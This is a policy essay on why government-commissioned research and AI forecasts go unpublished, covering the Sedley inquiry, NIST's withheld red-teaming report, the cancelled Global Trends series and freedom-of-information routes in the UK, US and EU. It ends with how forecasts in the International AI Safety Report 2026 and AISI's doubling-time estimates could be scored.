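Departments that keep no records produce what Sedley calls "ghost research". The officials who commissioned a study move to other jobs, nobody else knows it exists, and its results go unused. A three-month forecasting contract supervised by a small team could easily disappear like this.

He also found delays that poor records can't explain. On 4 March 2014 the BBC reported that Downing Street had blocked an official analysis that undercut ministers' claims about immigration and unemployment. Downing Street sources told the BBC that the analysis wasn't finished. The Home Office published it two days later. The timing strongly suggests that the BBC's story prompted the release, though the analysis may have needed only a final check.

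The food-bank study also contradicted a minister, Lord Freud, who had rejected any link between the government's benefit reforms and the growing use of food banks. The researchers found that changes to benefits often contributed to the financial crises that led people to use them. Defra blamed the delay on quality checks, but the researchers said that the first peer review had been positive and that concerns about the effect on policy came only afterwards.

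Two of the nine cases involved something close to a commissioned forecast. Researchers at the University of Sheffield predicted that a minimum price of 45p per unit of alcohol would, after ten years, prevent about 625 deaths a year, against about 15 for a ban on sales below cost price. Their study came out on the day the government rejected the minimum price and chose the ban, so MPs couldn't compare the two estimates before the decision. The researchers said, however, that nobody had barred them from publishing and that they had agreed from the start to time the release to the government's response, so the delay was a milder fault than suppression.

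Defra blacked out large sections of a study on the effects of shale gas drilling on the rural economy before releasing it. It argued that disclosing officials' early thinking could close down discussion. Defra used this argument from candour to withhold predictions of the kind that an AI forecasting contract would produce. The Information Commissioner later made Defra release the full text.

Sedley concluded that political concerns had delayed publication in several cases, but found "no recent evidence of the indefinite suppression of research". He thought most external studies were probably published without undue delay. Rutter, who had contributed to the inquiry, agreed in *Cock-up, not conspiracy, conceals evidence for policy* that the main problem was disorder. She wrote that this would not surprise anyone who had worked inside government.

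The inquiry's finding about suppression is weaker than it appears, because its method was much better at detecting delay. People can compare the dates once a late report appears, but an investigator can't find a study that nobody recorded, leaked or released, and most departments couldn't list what they had commissioned. A department can withhold research for good, as in 2007, when the home secretary declined to publish a University of Bristol study that opposed raising the minimum age for marriage visas. The researchers published it themselves, and the history came out through a Supreme Court judgment.

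Sedley's main remedy was a public register of all research that government commissions from outsiders, with a timetable for each study. Jonathan Portes, an economist and former government adviser, warned him that ministers who could no longer delay or redraft awkward research would commission less of it. Sedley replied that departments with registers were among the most active in research. This doesn't fully answer Portes, because departments that do a lot of research also have more need of a register. A register can show that a report is late, but it doesn't make anyone release it. Rutter pointed out that the environment and health departments, which both had databases, featured in several of the cases of delay.

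### The government's reply and later reforms

In June 2017 Baroness O'Neill asked in the House of Lords what the government was doing about the register. The minister, Lord Young of Cookham, replied that departments could already publish research on GOV.UK and that the government was improving the site's search tools (Hansard, the official record of Parliament, 2017). The inquiry had heard no favourable comments about finding research on GOV.UK. But better search tools would not have shown which research was missing from the site, as the register would have.

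Lord Young said that the head of the Treasury had written to all department heads to remind them to publish promptly. He stressed that the inquiry had found delay and not suppression. Baroness Hollis objected that delay is "effectively suppression" when a study appears after the relevant debate or while Parliament is on holiday.

The rules have become firmer since then. The 2021 protocol added advance publication of analysis plans, and the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Further guidance* refers departments to it. In 2021 the Cabinet Office also set up an Evaluation Task Force, which, according to a UK Government policy paper, holds departments to account for the transparency of their evaluations (studies of how well government programmes worked, not tests of AI models).

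The task force now runs a registry of these studies. Under the UK Government's *Guidance on using the Evaluation Registry* (2024), departments should publish their findings by default, and if a department persistently fails to register its studies, officials tell the statistics regulator and the Treasury teams that control spending. That gives departments a financial reason to comply. The registry is close to the one Sedley wanted, but it covers only evaluations of government programmes, so it excludes forecasts of what AI models will be able to do in 2028.

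Promises to follow the protocol don't necessarily change anything. The Welsh Government pledged in 2016 to keep publishing under it. The Open Government Partnership's review, *Government Social Research Publication Protocol*, found no evidence that the pledge had increased access. But Wales was already following the protocol, so the review is poor evidence of what the rules would achieve in a department that has been ignoring them.

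### NIST's unpublished red-teaming report

In October 2024 NIST held a red-teaming exercise, an evaluation rather than a forecast, in which outside researchers looked for weaknesses in several AI systems.

In the blog post *unofficial publication* (2025), a participant writes that the group wrote a report on the vulnerabilities it had found and that it was "never published". The participant gives the date as January 2025, the month President Trump returned to office, and invites readers to draw their own conclusions.

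In August 2025, WIRED reported that NIST had withheld the findings of an AI vulnerability study to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. It cited several people familiar with the matter, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. A former NIST staff member said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden. If so, the problem began before the change of president, and cautious officials may have shelved the report without any order from Trump's team. The new administration could still have released it.

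NIST has given no explanation of its own. The Decoder reports that the agency and the Commerce Department declined to comment, while WIRED reports that they didn't respond. WIRED's sources agreed with one another, which makes their account credible, but it is hard to check because they were anonymous. WIRED also reported that the exercise had exposed shortcomings in NIST's own guidance for testing AI, which could have embarrassed the agency under any president. The administration's July 2025 AI plan called for the same kind of testing, so if the administration objected to the report, it was probably because of the vocabulary or authorship, not the red-teaming.

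In November 2025 NIST did publish a report that included red-teaming. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven AI applications. The scenarios were called TV Spoilers, Meal Planner and Pathfinder. NIST used direct model testing, red-teaming and field testing, then assessed the applications by annotating the conversations and questioning the testers.

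The ARIA report doesn't appear to be a late release of the missing report on the October exercise, although NIST ran both projects through ARIA and they share one method. According to WIRED, the October participants tested Meta's language model Llama and products from three companies, including a generator of video avatars and a system for blocking attacks on AI. Those products don't fit the pilot's three scenarios. The abstract of the ARIA report doesn't name the five organisations or mention the October exercise, so a company may have taken part in both, and some October data could appear in the later report.

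The publication of the report by Amironesei and colleagues weakens the idea that NIST had stopped releasing all work of this type. But it probably carried different risks from the October report, because it mainly explains a procedure, while the October participants listed specific weaknesses in named companies' products.

### The cancelled Global Trends report

The American intelligence agencies used to publish a much longer-range forecast, *Global Trends*. From 1997 they issued a new edition every four or five years, looking 15 to 20 years ahead. Government staff wrote it without an outside supplier, and it was one of the few government forecasts that anyone could read.

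The reports that the series was cancelled are correct. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) announced a reorganisation on 20 August 2025. Its *Fact Sheet* on the changes (ODNI, 2025) confirms that Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, was eliminating the Strategic Futures Group, which produced the series. The 2025 edition already existed in draft. Gabbard's team reviewed it and concluded that it broke "professional analytic tradecraft standards", the intelligence agencies' rules for sound and impartial analysis. ODNI also accused its drafters of promoting political aims that conflicted with all of the President's national security priorities.

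Breaking the standards and conflicting with the president's priorities are two different complaints. A forecast can break the standards by ignoring evidence or overstating its confidence, but even a sound forecast will sometimes conflict with the president's priorities. The office hasn't shown which passages were at fault, so nobody outside can check whether the standards were broken. Saving money wasn't the stated reason. ODNI estimated savings of between $7 million and $40 million a year for each of four other bodies it was cutting back or closing, but gave no estimate for the futures group.

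Critics say Gabbard eliminated the Global Trends report because the draft warned about climate change. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* says former officials told The New York Times that these warnings had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, denied that the series ever had a political agenda. He isn't neutral, since the analysts prepared much of the draft while he was in office.

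The National Interest's *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future* defends these reports more generally, on the grounds that they identify possible problems decades away and don't recommend policies. This is a good reply to the charge of lobbying, but it doesn't fully answer the charge of bias, because analysts still choose which problems to include. Even without a recommendation, that choice can annoy a government, for example when a president who wants more oil drilling receives a forecast of droughts in 2045.

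Other official documents fit the critics' account. The agencies' annual threat assessment discussed climate change at length in 2019, during Trump's first term, but left it out in 2025, for the first time in over a decade. The 2026 assessment made only a passing reference to extreme weather, according to Sikorsky's *US Intelligence Community's 2026 Annual Threat Assessment Ignores Climate Change* (2026). Gabbard denied having told analysts to avoid the subject and said she had focused on the most direct threats, according to Axios' *Climate change taken off spy agencies' global threat list* (2025). Her denial and the critics' account could both be true if analysts had guessed what she wanted.

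None of these accounts describes what the draft said about AI, so there is no evidence that AI had anything to do with the cancellation. AI forecasting still suffered, because the agencies lost the team whose job was to look furthest ahead. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) still has a section on AI, but it covers threats "primarily during the next year". Straight Arrow News adds that a later president would find it hard to revive the series, because each edition takes months of work and normally comes out early in a new administration.

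The CIA later made a similar complaint about its own reports and let outsiders see more. In February 2026 its director ordered 19 products retracted or substantially revised for breaking tradecraft standards, and the agency released three of them with redactions. In *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, Stabile (2026) reports that former officials who read the three found no sign of bias or poor work. He argues that one of them, on women's role in recruiting for white supremacist violence, has held up well since 2021. Readers can check his view against the released text, which they can't do with claims about the *Global Trends* draft.

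### Which explanation fits which case

When a finished report doesn't appear, the common explanations are that the department lost track of it, that it was dangerous to publish, that it was embarrassing, or that it was of poor quality. The evidence for each varies widely between cases.

| Case | Poor records | Security | Political embarrassment | Low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK food-bank study, eight months late | None; Defra knew where it was | None | Contradicted a minister; authors say concerns about policy came late | Defra cited quality checks; authors say first review was positive |
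| UK marriage-visa study, withheld in 2007 | None | None | Opposed the home secretary's plan | Reviewers criticised the first draft; authors then revised it |
| DSIT's 2024 forecasting contract, no report found | Possible, since many departments had poor records in 2016 | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence |
| NIST red-teaming report, unpublished | None; participants wrote it and knew of it | Plausible from its contents, but no official has said so | Anonymous sources; timing | No public evidence |
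| *Global Trends* draft, cancelled in 2025 | None | Not the official reason; the series was public | Official complaint about the President's priorities; former officials | Official claim, with no examples |

Political embarrassment is best supported as an explanation in the *Global Trends* case, because the office itself complained that the draft conflicted with the President's priorities. In the NIST case, the evidence for it consists of anonymous sources and a suggestive date. There is no evidence for it in the case of DSIT's forecasts, and the simplest possibility is still that nobody asked for a public report.

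Low quality is the hardest explanation to judge, because it is often true but also always convenient for a department that wants to withhold a report. Reviewers said the first draft of the Bristol study had real faults, including sampling bias, but the Home Office still didn't publish the study after it was revised. Sedley proposed that departments should have doubtful studies independently assessed and publish any poor ones with a critique. That would work well for forecasts. A department that thinks a 20 per cent estimate is far too high can publish it alongside its own estimate of 5 per cent and explain the difference. Later events will help to show which was closer.

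Security is an easier reason for withholding a report to test, because it rarely applies to every page. NIST could have published how many people took part, what kinds of system they tested and what they learned about NIST's guidance, while leaving out anything an attacker could use. When a sponsor releases nothing, not even a title, security is a less convincing explanation, unless the project's existence is secret.

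Comparing many reports should also help distinguish poor records from embarrassment, because a disorganised department will lose or delay welcome and unwelcome findings alike, while an embarrassed one will mainly delay the unwelcome ones. If a department's welcome reports took 10 weeks to appear and its unwelcome ones took 30, bad filing would be a poor explanation. Sedley couldn't make this comparison, because most departments had no dates to give him and his nine cases came mostly from press reports, where awkward findings are overrepresented. Departments that follow the current protocol should now have many of those dates, along with a written reason for each delay beyond 12 weeks.

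## What access-to-information law can recover

An outsider who can't find a commissioned forecast can ask the government for it. The request can be short: "Please send me the final report and the list of questions from DSIT's AI forecasting contract with Rethink Priorities, which ended on 28 March 2024. If there was no final report, please say so." The last sentence may be the most useful, because under British law a department must normally confirm whether it holds the information. Even a refusal would usually show that the department has a report and is withholding it, which web searches couldn't establish.

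A researcher could send a similar request to CAISSI or the European AI Office about one of their own contracts. The procedures differ:

| | UK Freedom of Information Act | US Freedom of Information Act | EU Regulation 1049/2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer | 20 working days | 20 working days | 15 working days |
| Extra time | A reasonable period to weigh the public interest | Usually up to 10 working days, in unusual circumstances | 15 working days, in exceptional cases |
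| Public-interest test | For most exemptions | No general test, but the agency must foresee harm from disclosure | For commercial interests and decision-making, but not for security |
| First appeal | Internal review by the department | Appeal within the agency | Second ("confirmatory") application to the same institution |
| Next step | Information Commissioner, then a tribunal | Federal court | General Court, or a complaint to the European Ombudsman |

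All three laws cover only recorded information. If the forecasters gave their probabilities aloud in a meeting and nobody recorded them, a requester cannot obtain them.

### The British exemptions

The requester first has to work out who holds the report. The government scrapped DSIT in July 2026 and merged its responsibilities into a new business department, according to ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*. But the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* lists AISI and AI strategy among the functions moving to the Cabinet Office. Either department could hold records of a forecasting contract from early 2024, so it makes sense to write to both.

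A central government department can refuse a request that would take more than 24 hours of staff time to answer, which is £600 at the standard rate. Several departments refused on this ground when Sedley's inquiry asked for all their commissioned research. A request that names one contract, its supplier and its end date should take much less time.

If the department has the report, it will probably look first at the exemptions for unpublished research. Section 22 of the Act covers information that the authority already intended to publish when the request arrived, even if it hadn't set a date. Section 22A covers information from a research programme that is still running and will lead to a published report, if early release would cause harm. Neither fits this contract well, because the work ended more than two and a half years ago. To rely on section 22, the department would have to show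 that it had been planning to publish all that time.

Section 24 lets a department withhold information when national security requires it. A forecast of a model's score on a public test would rarely qualify, but a forecast that identified a weak point in the power grid might. If the forecasters used material from the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, section 23 would exempt that material without any public-interest test. A department can also refuse on security grounds to say whether it holds a document.

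The department's best argument is probably section 35, which protects information about the formulation of government policy. The department doesn't need to show that release would do damage, only that the information relates to policy-making. But it still has to weigh the public interest, and the case for secrecy usually weakens once ministers have made their decision. After that point, section 35 also stops protecting statistics that informed the decision. A projection calculated from past data might count as statistics, but an expert's personal estimate of 30 per cent looks more like opinion.

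In 2021 ministers planned to keep the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) outside the Freedom of Information Act, and the website openDemocracy asked for the evidence behind that decision. The business department refused under section 35. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which hears complaints about refusals, ruled in its *Decision notice* (2022) that the public interest favoured disclosure. The government then released its discussions, and openDemocracy's *Revealed* (2022) quotes experts who thought the discussions showed how weak the case for the exclusion was. The Data Brief's *Looking Behind the Curtain* (2022), a note on a barristers' website, calls the ruling useful guidance on section 35. A department could also struggle to withhold a commissioned forecast under section 35 if the forecast was evidence for a policy it has already announced.

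Section 36 covers some information that section 35 does not. It applies if a minister reasonably believes that disclosure would be likely to inhibit frank advice or otherwise harm the conduct of public affairs. The department must again weigh the public interest. The candour argument is less convincing when the supplier routinely publishes forecasts under its own name.

Two more exemptions protect the supplier. Section 41 applies when the department obtained the information from someone else and could be successfully sued for breach of confidence if it released it. A clause that binds only the supplier to secrecy doesn't help the department, because only the department could sue under it. Section 41 has no separate public-interest test, but a court would consider the public interest when deciding whether there was a breach. Section 43 covers trade secrets and harm to commercial interests,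 and is subject to the usual public-interest test. It might protect a supplier's daily rates or an unpublished forecasting model, but the model's probability estimate would rarely help a competitor.

Where the public-interest test applies, the department can withhold the information only if the case for secrecy outweighs the case for disclosure, so it must disclose if the two are equally strong. It must also consider releasing part of a document. The list of questions should be easier to obtain than the report, at least if officials wrote the questions. They couldn't claim to have received the list in confidence from the supplier, and a question such as "Will any model pass this test by 2027?" contains no frank advice.

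In the only AISI request to turn up, someone asked how the institute had chosen the guests for a conference in San Francisco, how much it would spend on their travel, and what the budget was. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology answered in a week and disclosed part of the information (*Response*, 2024). The speed is encouraging, but the request wasn't about research, so it gives little evidence of how the department would handle a request for a forecast. The ICO's rulings may include cases about AISI's research, but nobody has searched them for any.

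### Why ARIA is different

Parliament left ARIA outside the Freedom of Information Act, so a requester can't use the Act to obtain, for example, the agency's correspondence with Epoch AI about chips. The Act would still cover a copy held by a government department.

ARIA is subject to a separate law, the Environmental Information Regulations. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2025) describes a request under them about Scoping Our Planet, an ARIA project that funds climate monitoring. In August 2024 the requester asked who had received grants, how much, and what research they had to deliver. ARIA replied that this wasn't environmental information. In October it gave him some of the details, including six of the awards, but still said the regulations didn't apply.

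The ICO disagreed. It reasoned that better monitoring could lead people to change their behaviour, which would affect the climate. The effect had to be "real and significant", though not necessarily more likely than not. Once the ICO had given ARIA this view, ARIA released the planned research outputs of 11 organisations, more than six months after the request. It withheld some details of the outputs planned by two of them, the University of St Andrews and Cranfield University.

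ARIA cited confidentiality clauses in its grant agreements, which covered any information the parties developed during the work. DSIT's Alignment Project agreement has almost identical wording. ARIA also had to show that disclosure would probably harm a legitimate economic interest, and the ICO accepted this only after reading the withheld passages and the two universities' explanations. The ICO upheld the redactions in March 2025, partly because ARIA had released nearly everything else, but found that ARIA had missed the 20-day deadline. Either side then had 28 days to appeal to the tribunal.

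These regulations could cover a few AI forecasts. If ARIA commissioned a prediction of how much electricity data centres will use in 2030, a requester could argue that the prediction was information about energy and emissions. The argument would be far-fetched for a forecast of cyberattacks.

### When an American supplier's report counts as internal

If CAISI had bought the same forecast, two exemptions in the US Freedom of Information Act could limit its release. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, and would matter less at CAISI, which leads unclassified evaluations, than at an intelligence agency. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtains from outside. Since a 2019 Supreme Court ruling, a company can generally rely on Exemption 4 if it actually keeps the information private, without proving that disclosure would cause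 it substantial competitive harm. A supplier would find it hard to claim that it keeps a report private when its contract lets the government publish it.

Exemption 5 is the most likely to cause difficulty. It protects "inter-agency or intra-agency" memorandums and letters that an opponent in a lawsuit couldn't normally obtain. An agency would usually claim the privilege for opinions and recommendations that officials consider before reaching a decision. That privilege could cover a probability that officials used in choosing a policy, but probably not a table of past test results. The agency must release any part it can reasonably separate from the exempt material.

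Many courts have decided that a report from an outside company can be an "intra-agency" document if the company was acting as a consultant to the agency, a doctrine called the consultant corollary. An early case, Soucie v. David in 1971, was about the Garwin Report, in which outside experts assessed plans for a supersonic airliner for the White House science office. The appeals court thought the exemption for intra-agency documents should be available even for outside experts' work, in a passage quoted in the Department of Justice's *U.S. Dept. of Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Assn*. A commissioned AI forecast closely resembles the Garwin Report, since both are outsiders' judgements of a technology the government has to make a decision about.

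The government lost the Klamath case in the U.S. Supreme Court in 2001. Native American tribes had sent the Interior Department documents about how to divide scarce water, and the department tried to withhold them as internal. The Court held that a document must be "intra-agency" before an agency can claim a privilege for it. The tribes' documents were not, because the tribes were arguing for a share of water that other people also wanted.

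The ruling didn't abolish the consultant corollary. The Department of Justice's *FOIA Guide, 2004 Edition* interprets the ruling as applying only to outsiders who promote their own interests against competing ones. According to the department's training slides, consultants can include both people with a formal, paid contract and unpaid volunteers whom an agency consults. On that view, NIST might treat its unpublished red-teaming report as internal, although outsiders wrote it.

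Courts have since extended the doctrine further. The Fifth Circuit's *Jobe v. NTSB* (2021) concerned messages between the agency's investigators of a sightseeing helicopter crash in Hawaii and outside experts whose help they had sought. The court ruled for the agency, although some of those experts worked for companies with a stake in the findings. An AI forecaster who works only from public data and has nothing to sell would be an easier case for the agency.

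But not every federal appeals court accepts the corollary, according to FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 5*. Miller (2024) argues for a narrower reading that would stop agencies from treating outside consultants' records as internal. This reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of "intra-agency", and it would make most commissioned forecasts easier to obtain. The case for the corollary is practical, since an agency without its own forecasters may need frank advice from outside. It also seems odd to protect a civil servant's forecast but not the same forecast from a contractor.

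A requester may therefore do better in one court than in another. Requesters can generally sue where they live, where the records are, or in Washington, D.C., whose appeals court has long accepted the corollary. They could also argue that a firm that stood to gain from its own recommendations, as Gladstone arguably did, resembles the tribes in Klamath, though the firm would have been working under contract and the tribes weren't.

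The requester has a good argument for obtaining the question list, even where courts accept the corollary. If the questions are in the signed contract, they are part of what the agency bought rather than advice about what it should do. An unfinished draft is much harder to obtain, and ODNI could probably use Exemption 5 to withhold most of the cancelled *Global Trends* edition even if none of it were classified.

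Access may soon also depend on where the records are kept. According to CNA, the administration planned to move CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to its science director and its national cyber director. The science director's office is subject to the Freedom of Information Act, but the President's closest advisers are not. If officials sent a forecast only to those advisers and kept no copy at CAISSI, requesters would have no legal right to it.

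Agencies often miss the 20-day limit, and the requester can then sue without waiting for an internal appeal, which is valuable for someone who can afford a lawyer. In March 2025, the Alliance Defending Freedom requested documents from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, but I have not found the outcome.

### The EU exceptions and the AI Act

If the AI Office had commissioned the forecast, the requester would apply to the European Commission under Regulation 1049/2001, without having to give a reason. Under Article 4, the Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine public security, defence or international relations, however strong the public interest in the document. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine commercial interests or the purpose of inspections, investigations and audits, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

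The same public-interest test applies to documents about a decision that the Commission hasn't yet made, if disclosure would seriously undermine its decision-making. Once the decision is made, the protection covers only opinions written for internal use. An outside contractor's report might not qualify as such an opinion, though the Commission could argue that it commissioned the report for its own deliberations.

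The exception that applies can depend on what the forecast is about. The forecast "There is a 40 per cent chance that some company will release a model with dangerous biological abilities by June 2028" names no company. If it did, the AI Office might use it to decide whom to inspect, and could refuse to release it while the inspection was under way. The Commission would still have to release any part of the report that the exceptions don't cover.

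Article 78 of the AI Act, which protects companies' secrets and the effectiveness of inspections, doesn't simply override this right of access. When a confidentiality rule and the access regulation both apply, EU courts try to give effect to both. In some fields, such as merger control, they have let the Commission presume that a whole category of documents is confidential, so it can refuse access without examining each one. The AI Office could ask for a similar presumption for its enforcement files. Its argument would be good for documents that companies had to hand over, but weak for a forecast based on published papers. No ruling on this point has turned up.

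A case about an earlier AI project shows how the courts might treat commissioned research. Patrick Breyer, a German politician, asked an EU agency for documents about iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project to test an automated lie detector for border checks. The agency released only some of them, withholding the rest to protect the developers' commercial interests. In December 2021 the EU's General Court annulled part of the refusal. It found that the agency should have released more of certain documents but could withhold much of the developers' own work. Breyer appealed and lost in 2023. Someone who asked the AI Office for a forecast could expect a similar outcome, with a better chance of obtaining the general findings than the supplier's methods.

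Complaining to the European Ombudsman is cheaper than going to court, but the Ombudsman can only recommend that the Commission release a document. The court can annul a refusal, though the Commission then has to make a new decision and may refuse again for a different reason. By then, the period covered by a 12-month forecast would probably have ended.

### Reports to legislatures

A legislature can require a report that does not yet exist, but a person making an access-to-information request cannot. The US defence law for fiscal year 2026 does this for AI. Section 1535, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), required the Secretary of Defense to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair the committee.

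The Deputy Secretary must send the committee's findings to Congress by 31 January 2027. The report must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex, and the Deputy Secretary must make the unclassified part public whatever the committee finds. The law doesn't set a date for publication or limit what can go into the annex. The department could therefore put all its probabilities in the annex, publish the rest and still comply.

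The committee must analyse the "forecasted trajectory" of technologies that could lead to artificial general intelligence, over several time horizons, and assess what adversaries might do with AI. Congress didn't ask for probabilities or resolution criteria, so the committee could meet its duty by describing possible developments. It could also buy forecasts from outside suppliers, but the law doesn't require it to.

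It isn't clear whether the committee exists. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public evidence by 30 June that the Pentagon had set it up or that it had met, and one news search and one web search found no later evidence. The Pentagon doesn't have to announce either step, so the committee may be working without public notice. It has no staff or budget of its own and needs to meet only every three months. Basumallik and colleagues point out that it may meet just three or four times before the report is due, and that its busy members may leave the work to subordinates who prefer to avoid difficult disagreements.

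If the report is late, someone in Congress has to press for it. *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026) reproduces a letter that Senator Jim Banks sent to the Secretary in March about the committee's importance for competition with China. He asked for a staff briefing within 60 days. Members of the public can't easily enforce a reporting duty in court, but once the report exists they can request it under the Freedom of Information Act. The department would struggle to justify withholding the unclassified part, since Congress has ordered it to publish that part. The committee lasts until 31 December 2027, so Congress will have 11 months to ask for an update.

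Britain relies more on ministers' choices and on pressure from MPs. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that Andy Burnham asked AISI to publish its letter of 29 November 2026 while he was giving evidence on AI to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister. The letter was online that afternoon. A member of the public who had requested it could have waited 20 working days and then been refused under section 35. But Burnham wanted to draw attention to the letter's warning, so its release doesn't show what would happen to a forecast that embarrassed him.

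In such cases, MPs have a stronger power, a House of Commons motion called a humble address that orders ministers to hand over particular papers. In January 2018 MPs used one to obtain the government's leaked forecasts of how Brexit would affect the economy, and a Commons committee later published them. A majority of MPs must support or at least not oppose the motion, so it is unlikely to help with a small contract that few of them have heard of. A single MP can still ask in a written question whether the contract produced a report and whether the minister will publish it. This takes little effort and obliges a minister to reply on the record.

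## Which government-sponsored AI forecasts can be scored

A commissioned forecast may be written in a way that nobody can check, even when an outsider obtains it. Readers can score a forecast if it is public and dated, gives a probability or a quantity, and comes with a rule for deciding what happened. The five government-backed projects below range from a report that mostly avoids probabilities to a tournament that scored thousands of people.

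### The International AI Safety Report 2026

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out on 3 February 2026. The British government commissioned it, according to a German version of the press release, *Der International AI Safety Report 2026 zeigt rasante Veränderungen und neue Risiken* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026).

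The £720,000 delivery contract went to Mila, the institute of the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio. DSIT said in its notice that ministers had appointed Bengio directly and had agreed to extend his term by 12 months. As chair, he decides the report's final scope, chooses the writers and senior advisers, and manages the drafting. One reason DSIT gave for hiring the writers through Mila was to make them accountable to him.

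The writing team had full discretion over the content. Staff at AISI and Mila ran the secretariat. Reviewers included nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, as well as companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The writers incorporated reviewers' comments where they thought it appropriate. These rules protect the findings well against interference, although a government that disliked one edition could appoint a different chair for the next.

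The 2026 edition is narrower than its predecessor. It focuses on risks from the most capable AI systems and leaves out bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. A footnote lists these omissions.

On the pace of progress, Bengio and colleagues conclude that by 2030 AI could plausibly slow down or plateau, continue to improve at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. They illustrate this range with four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries:

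| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do some tasks that take people hours, but need a lot of human help |
| Progress slows | Work as useful assistants that can use a computer and correct their own errors |
| Progress continues | Do many professional tasks on a computer that might take a person a month |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks and pursue broad goals on their own |

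The scenarios have a date but no probabilities. Almost anything that happens by 2030 would fit one of them, so the full range can hardly be wrong.

The writers justify this caution by saying that researchers can't reliably predict when AI systems will gain particular capabilities, and they advise governments to plan for several scenarios. But a forecaster with no idea which of four scenarios will occur could express that ignorance by giving each one a probability of 25 per cent, and readers could score that forecast.

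For a question with several possible answers, the usual Brier score adds up the squared errors for each answer, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 25 per cent to each of the four scenarios would score 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, whichever one occurred. One who gave 40 per cent to the right scenario and 20 per cent to each of the others would score 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48. The OECD would have to define its scenarios more precisely before forecasts could be scored this way, because two honest judges could disagree about whether a system was a "useful assistant" or an "expert collaborator".

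The report also projects some trends to specific dates. It cites a finding that AI systems can complete software tasks that take experts 30 minutes, with an 80 per cent success rate, and that the length of task they can complete has been doubling about every seven months. If that trend continues, systems could complete tasks of several hours by 2027 and of several days by 2030. If the computing power used to train the largest models keeps growing fivefold each year, it could be about 3,000 times greater by 2030. These projections all depend on the trends continuing, and the report doesn't say how likely that is. If systems still struggle with one-hour tasks at the end of 2027, that would show that the trend didn't continue, but it wouldn't make the conditional projection wrong.

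The report's probabilities for specific dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that studies how to forecast well. Experts in an FRI study gave AI models a 50 per cent chance of reaching 55 per cent accuracy by 2027 on undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics questions, and a 50 per cent chance of reaching 75 per cent accuracy by 2030.

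These forecasts are much easier to check than the scenarios, but the report doesn't specify some details needed to score them. "By 2027" could mean the start of the year or the end. A model may also score higher if it gets several attempts at each problem or more computing power, and a benchmark's owner may correct faulty questions after the forecast is made. FRI's study may have settled these points, so anyone scoring the forecasts should use its rules rather than the report's one-sentence summary.

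Even with perfect rules, the Brier score could not show how accurate these two forecasts were, because a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25. The experts would get the same score whether models passed both marks years early or never passed them. A better method is to treat 55 and 75 per cent as the experts' median estimates and measure how far each was from the actual result. With many such estimates, one could also count how often the results were higher. If the experts were neither too cautious nor too bold, about half of the results should be above their estimates.

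Bengio and colleagues also cite a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would speed up enough to fit six years of advances, like those from 2018 to 2024, into two. AI forecasting experts gave a median estimate of 20 per cent, while superforecasters, who are generalists skilled at forecasting, gave 8 per cent. The superforecasters' estimate apparently rose to 18 per cent for a world in which AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long research projects.

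The report's summary of this forecast gives the period only as "the next few years" and doesn't explain how to measure six years of progress. If the full study gives an exact period and a measure, readers can score the two groups against each other, but one result will be weak evidence of which group forecasts better. If the acceleration happens, the experts will score 0.64 and the superforecasters about 0.85. If it doesn't, they will score 0.04 and about 0.006. Readers can score the 18 per cent figure only if AI systems first become that good at research.

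These probabilities don't show that the UK government commissioned forecasts. Bengio writes in his foreword that the team drew on new research by the OECD and FRI, but he doesn't say who paid for it. Britain paid for the report that brought the numbers to ministers' attention, but the forecasters are responsible for their accuracy.

### AISI's doubling times

AISI has published more precise numbers than the safety report's range, though on a narrower subject. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading AI models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised that to 4.7 months. Newer models then exceeded both trends.

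Over six months, a doubling time of 8 months multiplies the task length by 2^(6/8), or about 1.7, while a doubling time of 4.7 months multiplies it by 2^(6/4.7), or about 2.4. Models that could handle one-hour tasks at the start would handle tasks of about 1 hour 40 minutes on the slower trend and about 2 hours 25 minutes on the faster one. After a year, they would handle tasks of about 2.8 hours on the slower trend and 5.9 hours on the faster one.

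A revision this large in three months is not very surprising, because two or three unusually strong models can shorten the estimated doubling time considerably. Researchers usually estimate it by plotting each leading model's task length against its release date, on a scale where steady doubling makes a straight line, and fitting a line to the points. There are only a few leading models, and the newest are at the end of the line, where they affect its slope most.

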